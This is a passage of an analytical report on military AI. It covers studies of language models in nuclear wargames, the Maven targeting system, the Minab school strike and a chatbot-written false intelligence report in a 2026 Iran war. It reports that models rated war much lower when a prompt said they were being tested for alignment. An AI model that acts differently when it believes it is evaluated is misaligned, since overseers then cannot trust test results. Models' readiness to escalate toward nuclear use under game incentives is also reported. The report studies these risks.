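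Payne reported tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, or 20 of 21. Claude reached that level in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full-scale nuclear war occurred in three games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or gestures, a milder measure than tactical nuclear use.

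The figure for tactical use may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Payne gave every action a hidden number and counted anything from 450 upwards as tactical use. This includes a limited nuclear strike (450), but also a threat against the enemy's cities (850) and a final warning (950), neither of which involves firing a weapon. Payne notes three cases where models made strategic threats when nobody had crossed the nuclear threshold. If these came from three different games in which nobody fired later, nuclear weapons were fired in 17 of 21 games, or 81%.

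The simulation also added accidents. Once a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher, never lower. Accidents happened in 86% of games, and two of them turned lesser choices by GPT-5.2 into full-scale nuclear war, which only Gemini chose deliberately.

The scoring matters even more, because each turn it gave ground to the side that took the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead won the game. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which Payne finds alarming, but under these rules a model that conceded while its opponent did not would have lost ground.

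GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it lost every game and usually stopped at nuclear posturing. With one, it escalated to tactical nuclear use in every game and won six of eight. Twice, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's history of restraint just before GPT-5.2 attacked with nuclear weapons. But the games with deadlines also had more desperate scenarios, including one in which failure to act first meant "certain destruction," so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

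Payne's simulation had no human players for comparison, so it does not show that the models are readier to use nuclear weapons than officers playing the same game. People also escalate in wargames. A 1983 American exercise called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). Payne's simulation does show that the models can reason their way to nuclear use when the rules reward it, and that the same model can behave very differently in two scenarios.

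### Why other studies found less nuclear use

Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected the same escalation but did not see it at first. In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), models played two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, setting their own goals and describing their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, though they staged some nuclear demonstrations. When the analysts gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons, the models again avoided war. Nuclear use began only when the analysts told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

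League and Dawson suggest that the escalation may come from the rules and goals of a game rather than from a built-in tendency toward violence. Others attribute it to the models' training text, which includes a great deal of Cold War writing on coercion. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and changed both the goals and the form of the moves in Payne's design, so they can't say which change mattered. They propose running a few hundred games with one model to find out.

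Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, went furthest in removing the incentive to escalate, since their test had no score and no opponent. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about crises, and asked eight models to recommend a course of action from a short list. They ran every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended threatening to use them 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

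These results are closer to Payne's than they seem, because his 95% is a share of games and the "under 2%" here is a share of answers. An average game in his simulation had about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one use. To reach 95% of games, the chance per decision would have to be about 9%. The difference in counting therefore explains part of the gap, and the rest probably comes from the rules, the opponent and the choice of models.

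Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested an extreme case in which a launch always won. On the last turn of a fictional contest, a model advised the only nuclear-armed country, whose enemy could not retaliate. Five of the nine models launched in at least two-thirds of runs in every scenario and language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less likely to launch when its side was already winning easily, doing so in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%.

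| Study | What the models did | Did escalation help them win? | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Played 21 full games | Yes, it gained ground | 95% of games, counting some threats |
| Touchent | Made one final move | Yes, a launch always won | Most runs for five of nine models |
| League and Dawson | Played a few games of each of three versions | No score, but one side had a goal in the third version | Only in the third version |
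| Jensen and colleagues | Answered single questions | No score | Under 2% of crisis answers |

Across these studies, nuclear use is more common where the reward for it is greater. This fits League and Dawson's explanation, but the studies also used different models and scenarios, which could account for the pattern. The explanation is only partly reassuring, because real governments have goals and would give those goals to any model they used for advice.

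### Models as advisers

Critics object that no leader would let a chatbot decide on nuclear war, and Payne agrees. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of such decisions.

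The objection is weaker for models that only advise. Axios reports that the US military used Claude during the raid on Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) expects armed forces to use models soon in combat decisions well below the nuclear level. It then matters which facts sway a model's advice and how consistent that advice is.

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, to rate from 0 to 100 whether it would order a military intervention. He varied seven facts about five invented crises to make 640 versions and ran each one 100 times. Strong domestic support raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. Heavy civilian deaths, military deaths or economic damage each lowered it by only six to eight points. On one scenario, the average score ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for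 Claude Sonnet 3.5, so the choice of model could matter as much as the facts of the crisis.

In this experiment a "high" chance of victory meant at least 70% and a "low" one at most 30%, the same odds as the good and bad weapon in the bargaining example. A model that relies so heavily on this number will carry any mistake in it into its advice. If a ministry overrates its drones and tells the model that its chance of victory is high, the model will be more likely to recommend war. Language models could therefore worsen the older problem of misjudging strength, even if no fighting happens at machine speed.

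Newer models also weigh the chance of success heavily, though a single sentence in the prompt can change that. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin 2026) collected 12,800 ratings from 20 current models of their willingness to start a war. The average was about 21 out of 100. It fell to 7 when the prompt began by saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, and every model's score dropped. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models without that sentence, but for only eight with it. A defence ministry that tests a model openly may therefore get less warlike answers than its officers will get when they use it.

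Models also give different advice when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times in the same words, changing only the order of the options, and models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of crisis prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, since real nuclear doctrines differ.

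A careful staff could ask a model the same question twenty times and treat a wide spread of answers as a warning, but officers with three minutes to respond would probably ask once. They would also find it hard to spot another weakness, which League and Dawson describe. In their Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened in the game, which suggests that it was repeating history instead of reasoning about the situation.

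### Does the fear of losing control restrain leaders?

The bargaining model assumes that governments choose war, so it does not directly describe a clash that nobody chose. But it can include the fear of such a clash as a cost. In the earlier case, robots cut the cost of war to 5 a side and so lowered the limit on disagreement to 10 points. If leaders believe that any clash has a 10% chance of running out of control and costing each side 100, the expected cost rises to 14.5 a side, and they can disagree by up to 29 points and still settle. This restores almost all the room for disagreement that the robots removed.

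That restraint depends on leaders believing in the danger. Leaders who trust their systems too much will ignore the 10%. RAND's players also show how a government might exploit the danger by giving its machines more freedom to fire so that its rival backs down. If both governments do this, the accident they hope to avoid becomes more likely.

Fear has the opposite effect when striking first gives a large advantage. Suppose two evenly matched governments are dividing something worth 100. Peace gives each of them 50. In a war, the winner takes everything, but each side loses 15 by fighting. A government that strikes first wins 60% of the time, and one that waits and is hit first wins 40%. Striking an opponent who meant to wait is worth 45, which is less than peace, so neither government wants to attack if it expects the other to wait. But waiting while the opponent strikes is worth only 25,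 and if both attack at once each gets 35. A government comparing these payoffs will strike if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival is about to.

Now suppose machine speed makes striking first slightly more valuable, so that the side that does so wins 64% of the time. The threshold for attacking falls from one in three to one in fifteen. A cautious leader who would have waited out an ambiguous radar picture now has a reason to attack. Nobody could measure a difference of four percentage points in a weapon's effect in peacetime, yet it changes what a sensible government does in a crisis.

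Machine speed can also make it safer to wait. If automated defences stop most of an attack, striking first achieves less, and a government that doubts a warning can wait to see whether anything arrives. The effect of speed on a crisis therefore depends on whether it helps the side that fires first more than the side that defends.

Leaders who worry about reacting too slowly may authorise their machines in advance to fire, and the risk of escalation then depends largely on what the machines may fire at. If a ship's defences may only shoot down incoming missiles, they fire nothing at the enemy, so the exchange in the example of the two fleets ends after the first volley. If the same software may also attack the ship or base that launched the missiles, it will launch a second volley before anyone has asked whether the first was a mistake.

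## Artificial intelligence in the 2026 Iran war

Simulators and wargames give only limited evidence of how military AI will perform against an enemy. The largest real test so far began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Armies in Gaza and Ukraine had already used AI to find targets, but no major power had used it on this scale. Two mistakes involving AI later became public. Missiles hit a school that an American database still listed as a military site, and American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had written with a chatbot.

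### How Maven proposes targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone video. The current Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, covers much more of the work of choosing targets. It combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. Image-recognition software marks objects that might be launchers, vehicles or military buildings, and Maven also draws on the military's databases of known enemy sites. It uses this information to list possible targets, which staff check and a commander approves or rejects.

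A proposed target can therefore be wrong for two unrelated reasons. The recognition software may mislabel something in a picture, which is the kind of mistake Maven's 2024 accuracy scores measured. Or a database may hold an outdated record of a building, which can make the target wrong even if the software labels every picture correctly.

*Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, or one about every minute and a half if the strikes were spread evenly over 24 hours. Singer puts the total at more than 10,000 in four weeks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, reported 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and credited Maven with helping to make it possible (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Stanley's office promotes the software,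 so he had an interest in the claim.

An air force with enough staff can run a huge campaign without AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft dropped about 29,000 bombs and missiles in roughly a month without any comparable software. That figure doesn't match exactly with the number of strikes in the Iran war, because one target may take several bombs. Maven mainly saves people and time. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at CSET, reported in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could do with about 20 people the targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in 2003. In the Iran war, Maven cut the time needed to draw up lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, according to the Bloomberg investigation summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

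### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime. The mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, and other counts range from 150 to 175.

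The US military has not officially accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

Bloomberg's account of the cause came from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still labelled the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and the military's specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

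It remains unclear whether the building would have been attacked without AI. The record was wrong before Maven used it, and officers working by hand from the same database might have chosen the same target. But they would have spent longer on each target, and one might have looked at a recent photograph and noticed a school. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once headed Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections.

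*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, sounds more certain in its headline than in its text. The text attributes the findings to officials involved in an unreleased review, and lists old satellite imagery and staff cuts as causes alongside overreliance on AI.

Even a very accurate targeting process makes terrible mistakes when it strikes 1,000 targets in a day. If 99.9% of the first day's 1,000 targets were correct, one was wrong. A slower process that struck 100 targets a day and got 99% of them right would also hit one wrong target a day, despite having ten times the error rate. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows Maven's error rate in the war, or how many other mistakes remain unpublished.

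### What the military changed afterwards

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven software, The Yeshiva World reports, citing Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more publicly available information about civilian activity and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct an outdated entry in the military's main databases.

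These changes add software to guard against too much trust in software. Whether that works depends mostly on where the second check gets its information. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of wrong targets. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of wrong targets pass both. If both rely on the same faulty record, close to 10% pass. The new public information may therefore matter more than the new software, because a school's website or a street photograph does not depend on the military's old records.

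The version of Maven that foreign observers studied in the opening weeks no longer exists. The number of users also rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September, so at least half had used it for less than nine months. A rival cannot easily tell whether the extra checks have slowed Maven down, or whether the new users have made it more or less effective.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

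*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated through the US military in the spring, during the war. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military made plans to intercept the ship.

An analyst at Special Operations Command had written the report. The command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, and the analyst asked a chatbot to assess it. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) notes that decision-makers are used to treating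 documents in that format as reliable.

Just before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely and found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but CNN's text, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), says officials found the problem in the analyst's report.

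All of CNN's sources were anonymous, and some parts of the story have more support than others. Four people described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said military aircraft were already in the air. Only one source said that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war."

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was commercial or a government tool. A former senior official told CNN, however, that the government's tools were mostly copies of commercial ones. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026), a source also told CNN that this was not the intelligence community's only such error since AI tools began to spread through the government.

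The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked that inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, be given unrestricted access to investigate both this incident and the Minab strike. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the senators released nothing that independently established either failure. The senators also asked whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed.

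A mistaken boarding would have been a miscalculation as this report defines it, because the United States would have escalated on a wrong estimate of what China was doing. It is much less certain that the boarding would have led to war. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none of the chemicals. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, but the two governments settled the matter with apologies and compensation. A boarding in the middle of a war, with armed men on both sides, might have gone worse, but these cases suggest that China would probably have protested before using force.

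### When people trust machines too much

Keating calls the ship report a textbook case of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. Psychologists have studied this bias in the laboratory for decades, mostly with simulated cockpits.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to do tasks in a simple flight simulator while watching gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right but the aid was not. When the aid missed a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted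 it.

People over-trust machines more in some conditions than in others. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had volunteers supervise an automated system in a flight simulator while doing two other tasks. The volunteers noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who only supervised noticed almost all of them. On the first day of the war, Central Command staff had 1,000 targets to handle and software that usually worked, which are close to the worst conditions for noticing a mistake.

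A more accurate system can produce worse results if its users check it less carefully. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch 80% of its errors, so 2% of its answers are wrong and go unnoticed. If engineers halve the error rate to 5% but users then catch only 30% of the errors, the share of unnoticed wrong answers rises to 3.5%. If the engineers had cut the error rate to 2%, that share would have fallen to 1.4%, even with the less careful users. Armed forces therefore run the greatest risk when a system is accurate enough that its users stop checking it but not accurate enough to be used unchecked.

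How much people know about AI also affects how far they trust it. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with no experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice, those who knew a little were overconfident in it, and the overconfidence faded among those who knew more. If military users behave like these members of the public, many of Maven's 50,000 newest users may be overconfident.

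Other experiments suggest that the machine may not be the main problem. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants, and did not find that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than identical advice from a human expert. In one experiment, people were more willing to accept advice that matched their stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. That may help explain the ship report, because Iran's nuclear programme was a central issue in the war and officers would have found a shipment of nuclear components easy to believe.

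Automation bias also explains only part of what happened. The analyst may have trusted the chatbot too much, but the officials who planned the boarding apparently did not know about the chatbot. They trusted a colleague's report in a familiar format. Training them to doubt AI would not have helped unless the report had been labelled as AI-generated. The analyst had hidden the report's origin, probably without meaning to deceive anyone, by asking the software to make it look normal.

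### Bad intelligence without AI

One reply to stories like these is that intelligence was often wrong before AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and was an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers, who did not explain or even question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the information came from.

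History strongly supports the first part of the reply. The *Yinhe* accusation was a mistaken claim about a Chinese ship, Iran and an illegal weapon. The Belgrade bombing resembles Minab almost as closely. American planners meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but located it wrongly on the map, and they missed the mistake because their databases still placed the Chinese embassy at an address it had left three years earlier. Both errors happened without AI, so AI's presence in 2026 does not show that it caused the failures.

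AI could still change how often such mistakes happen, because it makes reports faster to produce. Suppose an intelligence staff writes 1,000 reports a month, 1% of them seriously wrong, and senior officers have time to check 500 thoroughly. About five bad reports go undetected. With AI, the same staff writes 5,000 reports, 0.5% of them seriously wrong. The officers can still check only 500, so about 22 bad reports go undetected, even though the error rate has halved. The staff could avoid this by spending the time AI saves on checking instead of writing, but an armed force that measures success in targets per day has little reason to do so.

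AI can also catch errors, and a different chatbot asked to find fault with the analyst's report might have stopped it in minutes. Public evidence can't settle which effect is larger, because journalists hear about reports that nearly caused a disaster but not about false reports that software corrected in the first draft.

### When the technology supplies the belief

British ministers in the 1930s misjudged the bomber, and French generals in 1940 misjudged the tank. People made those estimates themselves, including the casualty forecast that exaggerated the bomber's power. Governments can misjudge military AI in the same way, but they can also use it to assess what an enemy is doing, how strong the enemy is and whether the last attack worked.

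Earlier technology sometimes misled governments about their enemies. On 4 August 1964 the crews of two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a North Vietnamese attack, largely from radar and sonar contacts. Almost certainly no attack took place, but within days Congress passed the resolution that President Lyndon Johnson used to expand the war in Vietnam. A sonar operator has to interpret a noise, and an officer who doubts the interpretation can ask to hear the noise again. The chatbot in 2026 differed in that it supplied the interpretation itself, in sentences that could go straight into a report.

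The two kinds of mistake can reinforce each other. Singer writes that each side in the Iran war tried to work out whether it had destroyed its target or needed to strike again, and he lists this assessment among the tasks for which armed forces need AI. If software overcounts successful strikes and also helps compile the record of a campaign, its errors will lead leaders to overrate it. GAO spent years after the 1991 Gulf War checking pilots' claims against other records. Auditors of an AI-assisted war would need evidence that the software had not processed.

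### How outsiders could read the war

According to Singer's account of Chinese military plans, published in June 2026, the People's Liberation Army wants AI to help it attack an enemy's "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it. In its recent wargames it has also practised ways to "break intelligence", with AI systems on each side distorting what the other side sees. Planners in Beijing could find some encouragement for both aims in the war, where one outdated record and one mistaken cargo identification accidentally misled American forces. An enemy who could plant such errors deliberately could mislead those forces without shooting anything down.

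Chinese planners also have reason to envy Maven. It connects sensors, software and weapons, which Chinese officers complained in their journals that their own forces struggle to do. But a direct copy might not suit them. Singer describes a Chinese programme meant partly to let leaders in Beijing steer operations closely, while the Pentagon is giving Maven to every command and to the National Guard. China has learned from an American war before. In 1993, two years after American precision weapons helped defeat Iraq, China's leaders changed their military strategy to prepare for local wars under "high-technology" conditions, although Iraq had been a far weaker opponent than the one China expected to face.

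A Ukrainian drone developer told Military Times that the school strike in Minab had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). The Indian news agency IANS argued that American partners' trust in shared systems will depend partly on whether they can check AI-generated assessments themselves. An ally that cannot check them may hesitate to act on an American warning, even a correct one. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

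Pentagon officials drew a more favourable lesson but also acknowledged problems. Stanley called the results "magic on the battlefield," but in the same talk he said the department had underestimated how long wars would last. He said it was very good at the tactical uses of AI, but not yet at linking its data on supplies and procurement to prepare for a fight of 90 or 180 days. James Mazol, another senior official, said a shortage of secure computing power was one of the department's biggest challenges.

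### Does beating Iran show what AI would do against an equal?

The Iran war was a partial demonstration point because it settled some questions. It showed that a large military would trust software to help choose thousands of targets, and that such a system could keep working for weeks. Maven also faced an enemy who adapted. Singer writes that after the opening attacks, Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones overhead could find them, in a cycle that one military analysis called a "90-second war." Iran also used AI to track tankers and American helicopters.

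Iran could adapt only in limited ways. Israeli strikes in 2024 and 2025 had already destroyed much of its air defences, so American drones could stay overhead and keep sending pictures. The United States also chose the day the war began and could prepare its first targets in advance, many of them buildings that could not be moved. China has far more missiles than Iran and could attack the satellites, data links and airfields that Maven depends on. The war therefore showed what Maven can do when its data keep arriving, but gave very little evidence of what happens when an enemy cuts them off or fills them with false information.

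The war also did not test how well armed forces could sustain a long fight. The strikes lasted thirty-eight days, which is long for a war against a weaker state but short for one between great powers. Even so, the fighting used up air defence interceptors that Ukraine needed, and LUCAS drones were scarce when they first saw combat. Finding targets faster is less useful once an armed force runs short of weapons to fire at them.

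In the bargaining model, such an ambiguous demonstration can prevent a settlement. An American official can point to 13,000 targets, and a Chinese official can point to Minab and the ship. Suppose two states are evenly matched except that one has a Maven-like system that actually raises its chance of winning by five percentage points. The owner takes the war as proof that the system adds 20 points and puts its own chance at 70%, while its rival takes the war as proof that the system adds nothing and puts the owner's chance at 50%. They can still settle if war costs each side 15, as in the earlier example, but not if it costs each side only 5. If neither had seen the war, both might have admitted that they did not know how much the system helped.

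## Showing or hiding what AI can do: secrecy, demonstrations and proposed agreements

If Chinese planners underrate Maven after the Iran war, American officials could correct them by showing in detail what it does, but that would also show Chinese engineers what to attack. This dilemma limits how far rivals can correct each other's estimates in peacetime.

### What a government loses by showing a weapon

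A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but some capabilities depend on secrecy. In the 1960s the US Navy tracked Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret because the Soviets could have made their boats harder to hear. A spy ring eventually revealed the tracking, and the Navy needed years to recover part of the ability (Green and Long, 2017, *Invisible Doomsday Machines*).

A weapon cannot deter a rival who does not know about it, and an announcement without proof may look like a bluff. Proof is more convincing, but it lets the rival start work on a countermeasure. Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, described the American compromise in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

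In the bargaining model, secrecy leads to war only when a hidden advantage is worth more to one side than it would lose by fighting. Suppose secret software raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. B doesn't know this and will concede no more than 50 of the 100 points at stake. Each side would lose 15 points by fighting, so war is worth 55 points to A, and A fights. If A instead proves what the software can do, B will settle in line with the new odds, but it will also start on a countermeasure. A does better by showing the software only if it expects the countermeasure to remove less than 15 of its 20 extra points before they settle.

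Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that governments in a long peacetime rivalry have more reason to show secret capabilities than earlier scholars thought. A government is more likely to reveal a capability when it could replace that capability and the adversary would struggle to counter it. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to prove that Moscow was lying about the attack. This showed that the United States could listen in, but it had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

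Secrecy also leaves leaders poorly informed about their own weapons. Many players in classified American wargames lack clearance for the most secret weapons and have to trust that they will work. One wargamer quoted by Green and Long called these weapons "magic pixie dust." Holmes (2020) adds in *Article Review 145* that a weapon may do badly in war if its crews have never practised with it under realistic conditions.

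A government can sometimes show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Mahnken argues in *Selective Disclosure* that partial disclosure can also lead rivals to waste money on defences against something they only partly understand.

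### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

A crisis leaves a rival much less time to respond to what it has just seen. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a 2024 CSIS report, modelled a confrontation between a state that wants to change the status quo and one that defends it. They found three situations in which a government should consider showing a secret weapon:

- It is much stronger than its rival believes, and showing the weapon is safer than a larger show of force.
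- The two sides are about equal, but the rival's leaders are gambling, perhaps because of trouble at home, and the weapon might make them reconsider.
- Its forces have done badly in another war, and it wants to repair its reputation. The report expects Russia to show off new weapons for this reason.

A display of AI capability works only if the rival notices it and draws the intended conclusion. It can also provoke escalation, or give the rival time to prepare a defence if the crisis passes.

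The third situation weakens the other two. If states whose weapons have failed are especially keen to show new ones, a rival should be suspicious of any sudden display. Only a display that a weaker state could not have staged will convince it.

The model also suggests how the Iran war might affect what China reveals about its military AI. If Chinese leaders judge American AI by the school in Minab and the false cargo report, they will rate it low and have little reason to reveal their own systems. If they judge it by the 13,000 targets, they may want to reveal a capability that restores the balance.

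### Why an AI demonstration proves so little

A missile test is hard to fake because the missile has to fly. A film of drones finding their targets shows only that one version of the software succeeded once, in terrain and weather its owner chose. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of hitting each target. It has about a 5% chance of hitting at least eight of ten targets in a single run. An owner who films 20 runs has about a two-thirds chance of getting at least one such result, and can release that film and withhold the rest.

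Rivals would trust a test more if they chose the conditions, but they would then learn exactly where the software fails. Handing over code or full test records would be worse, because an enemy could search an exact copy for weaknesses, as the programs that beat the Go-playing program KataGo did.

Green and Long's conditions therefore favour hiding most military AI. Enemies can respond quickly, as Russia did when it jammed Excalibur shells within six weeks. Software built on a commercial model is easier to replace, so its owner loses less by showing it, but rivals with access to the same model will be less impressed. Frequent updates let the owner show last year's version and keep this year's secret, but rivals know this and have to guess how much better the hidden version is.

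### Counting missiles and checking software

During the Cold War, each superpower could check many of the other's claims from space. SALT I, signed in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers on each side and relied largely on satellites for verification. Silos take months to build and cannot be moved, so a count is still nearly right several months later.

Inspectors could check a drone's software by taking a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the program. If the fingerprint matched, they would know that the drone was running the approved version at the time of the check, but its operator could load a different version before they had left the base.

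Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so under SALT II, once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several. Governments could use a similar rule for AI, treating any type of drone that had ever attacked without a human command as autonomous, whatever software its owner said it was running. This would give both sides an agreed upper bound on the number of autonomous drones, but it would not show how well the drones fought.

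Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that people overstate the problem of rapid change in AI, since armed forces take years to absorb the technology. Commercial developers' testing standards are also partly public, so an agreement can refer to them more easily than to a secret weapons programme. This reasoning is persuasive for slow decisions, such as whether to automate part of nuclear command, but less so for a weapon's performance, which can change quickly. The US Army altered Patriot's performance six times in one short war by revising its software.

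### AI as an observer

AI might also make rivals easier to judge. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that the shift to software could make military strength harder to assess, but suggests that using AI to collect and analyse intelligence could make it far more visible and so prevent some wars. Research on satellites offers some support for this. The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke found that countries with reconnaissance satellites were less likely to take part in military disputes with heavy casualties. Such countries also tend to be rich and powerful, which makes the effect of the satellites harder to isolate.

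AI surveillance is better suited to counting military forces than to judging their quality. It can search thousands of images for new launchers or massing troops, but photographs cannot show how well a drone's software recognises a camouflaged tank.

In the bargaining model, the effect of better observation depends on the cost of war. In the earlier example, B's weapon gives it either a 70% or a 30% chance of winning, and only B knows which. When war cost each side 15, it followed half the time. If A has an AI system that always identifies the weapon correctly, A offers a strong B 55 and a weak B 15, and there is no war. B gets 35 on average, the same as without the system.

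If war instead costs each side 25, then without the AI system A would make a safe offer of 45, which B always accepts. With a perfect system, A would offer 45 to a strong B and only 5 to a weak one. The average offer to B would fall from 45 to 25, so B has a strong reason to blind or fool the system.

A system that is right only 80% of the time is more dangerous. When it reports that the weapon is weak, A offers 5, but one time in five the weapon is strong and B fights. This raises the overall risk of war from zero to 10%, whereas an equally accurate test on a copied weapon lowered the risk when war cost each side 15. Imperfect intelligence can therefore cause wars that would not have happened without it. If war cost each side 70 or more, as a nuclear war surely would, even a strong B would accept any offer, so the system could not cause a war in this way.

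*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that begin with no secrets and decide how much to arm before they bargain. It finds that states have reason to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. A government whose rival buys better surveillance might therefore hide more of its spending, or vary its deployments to make them harder to predict from past patterns.

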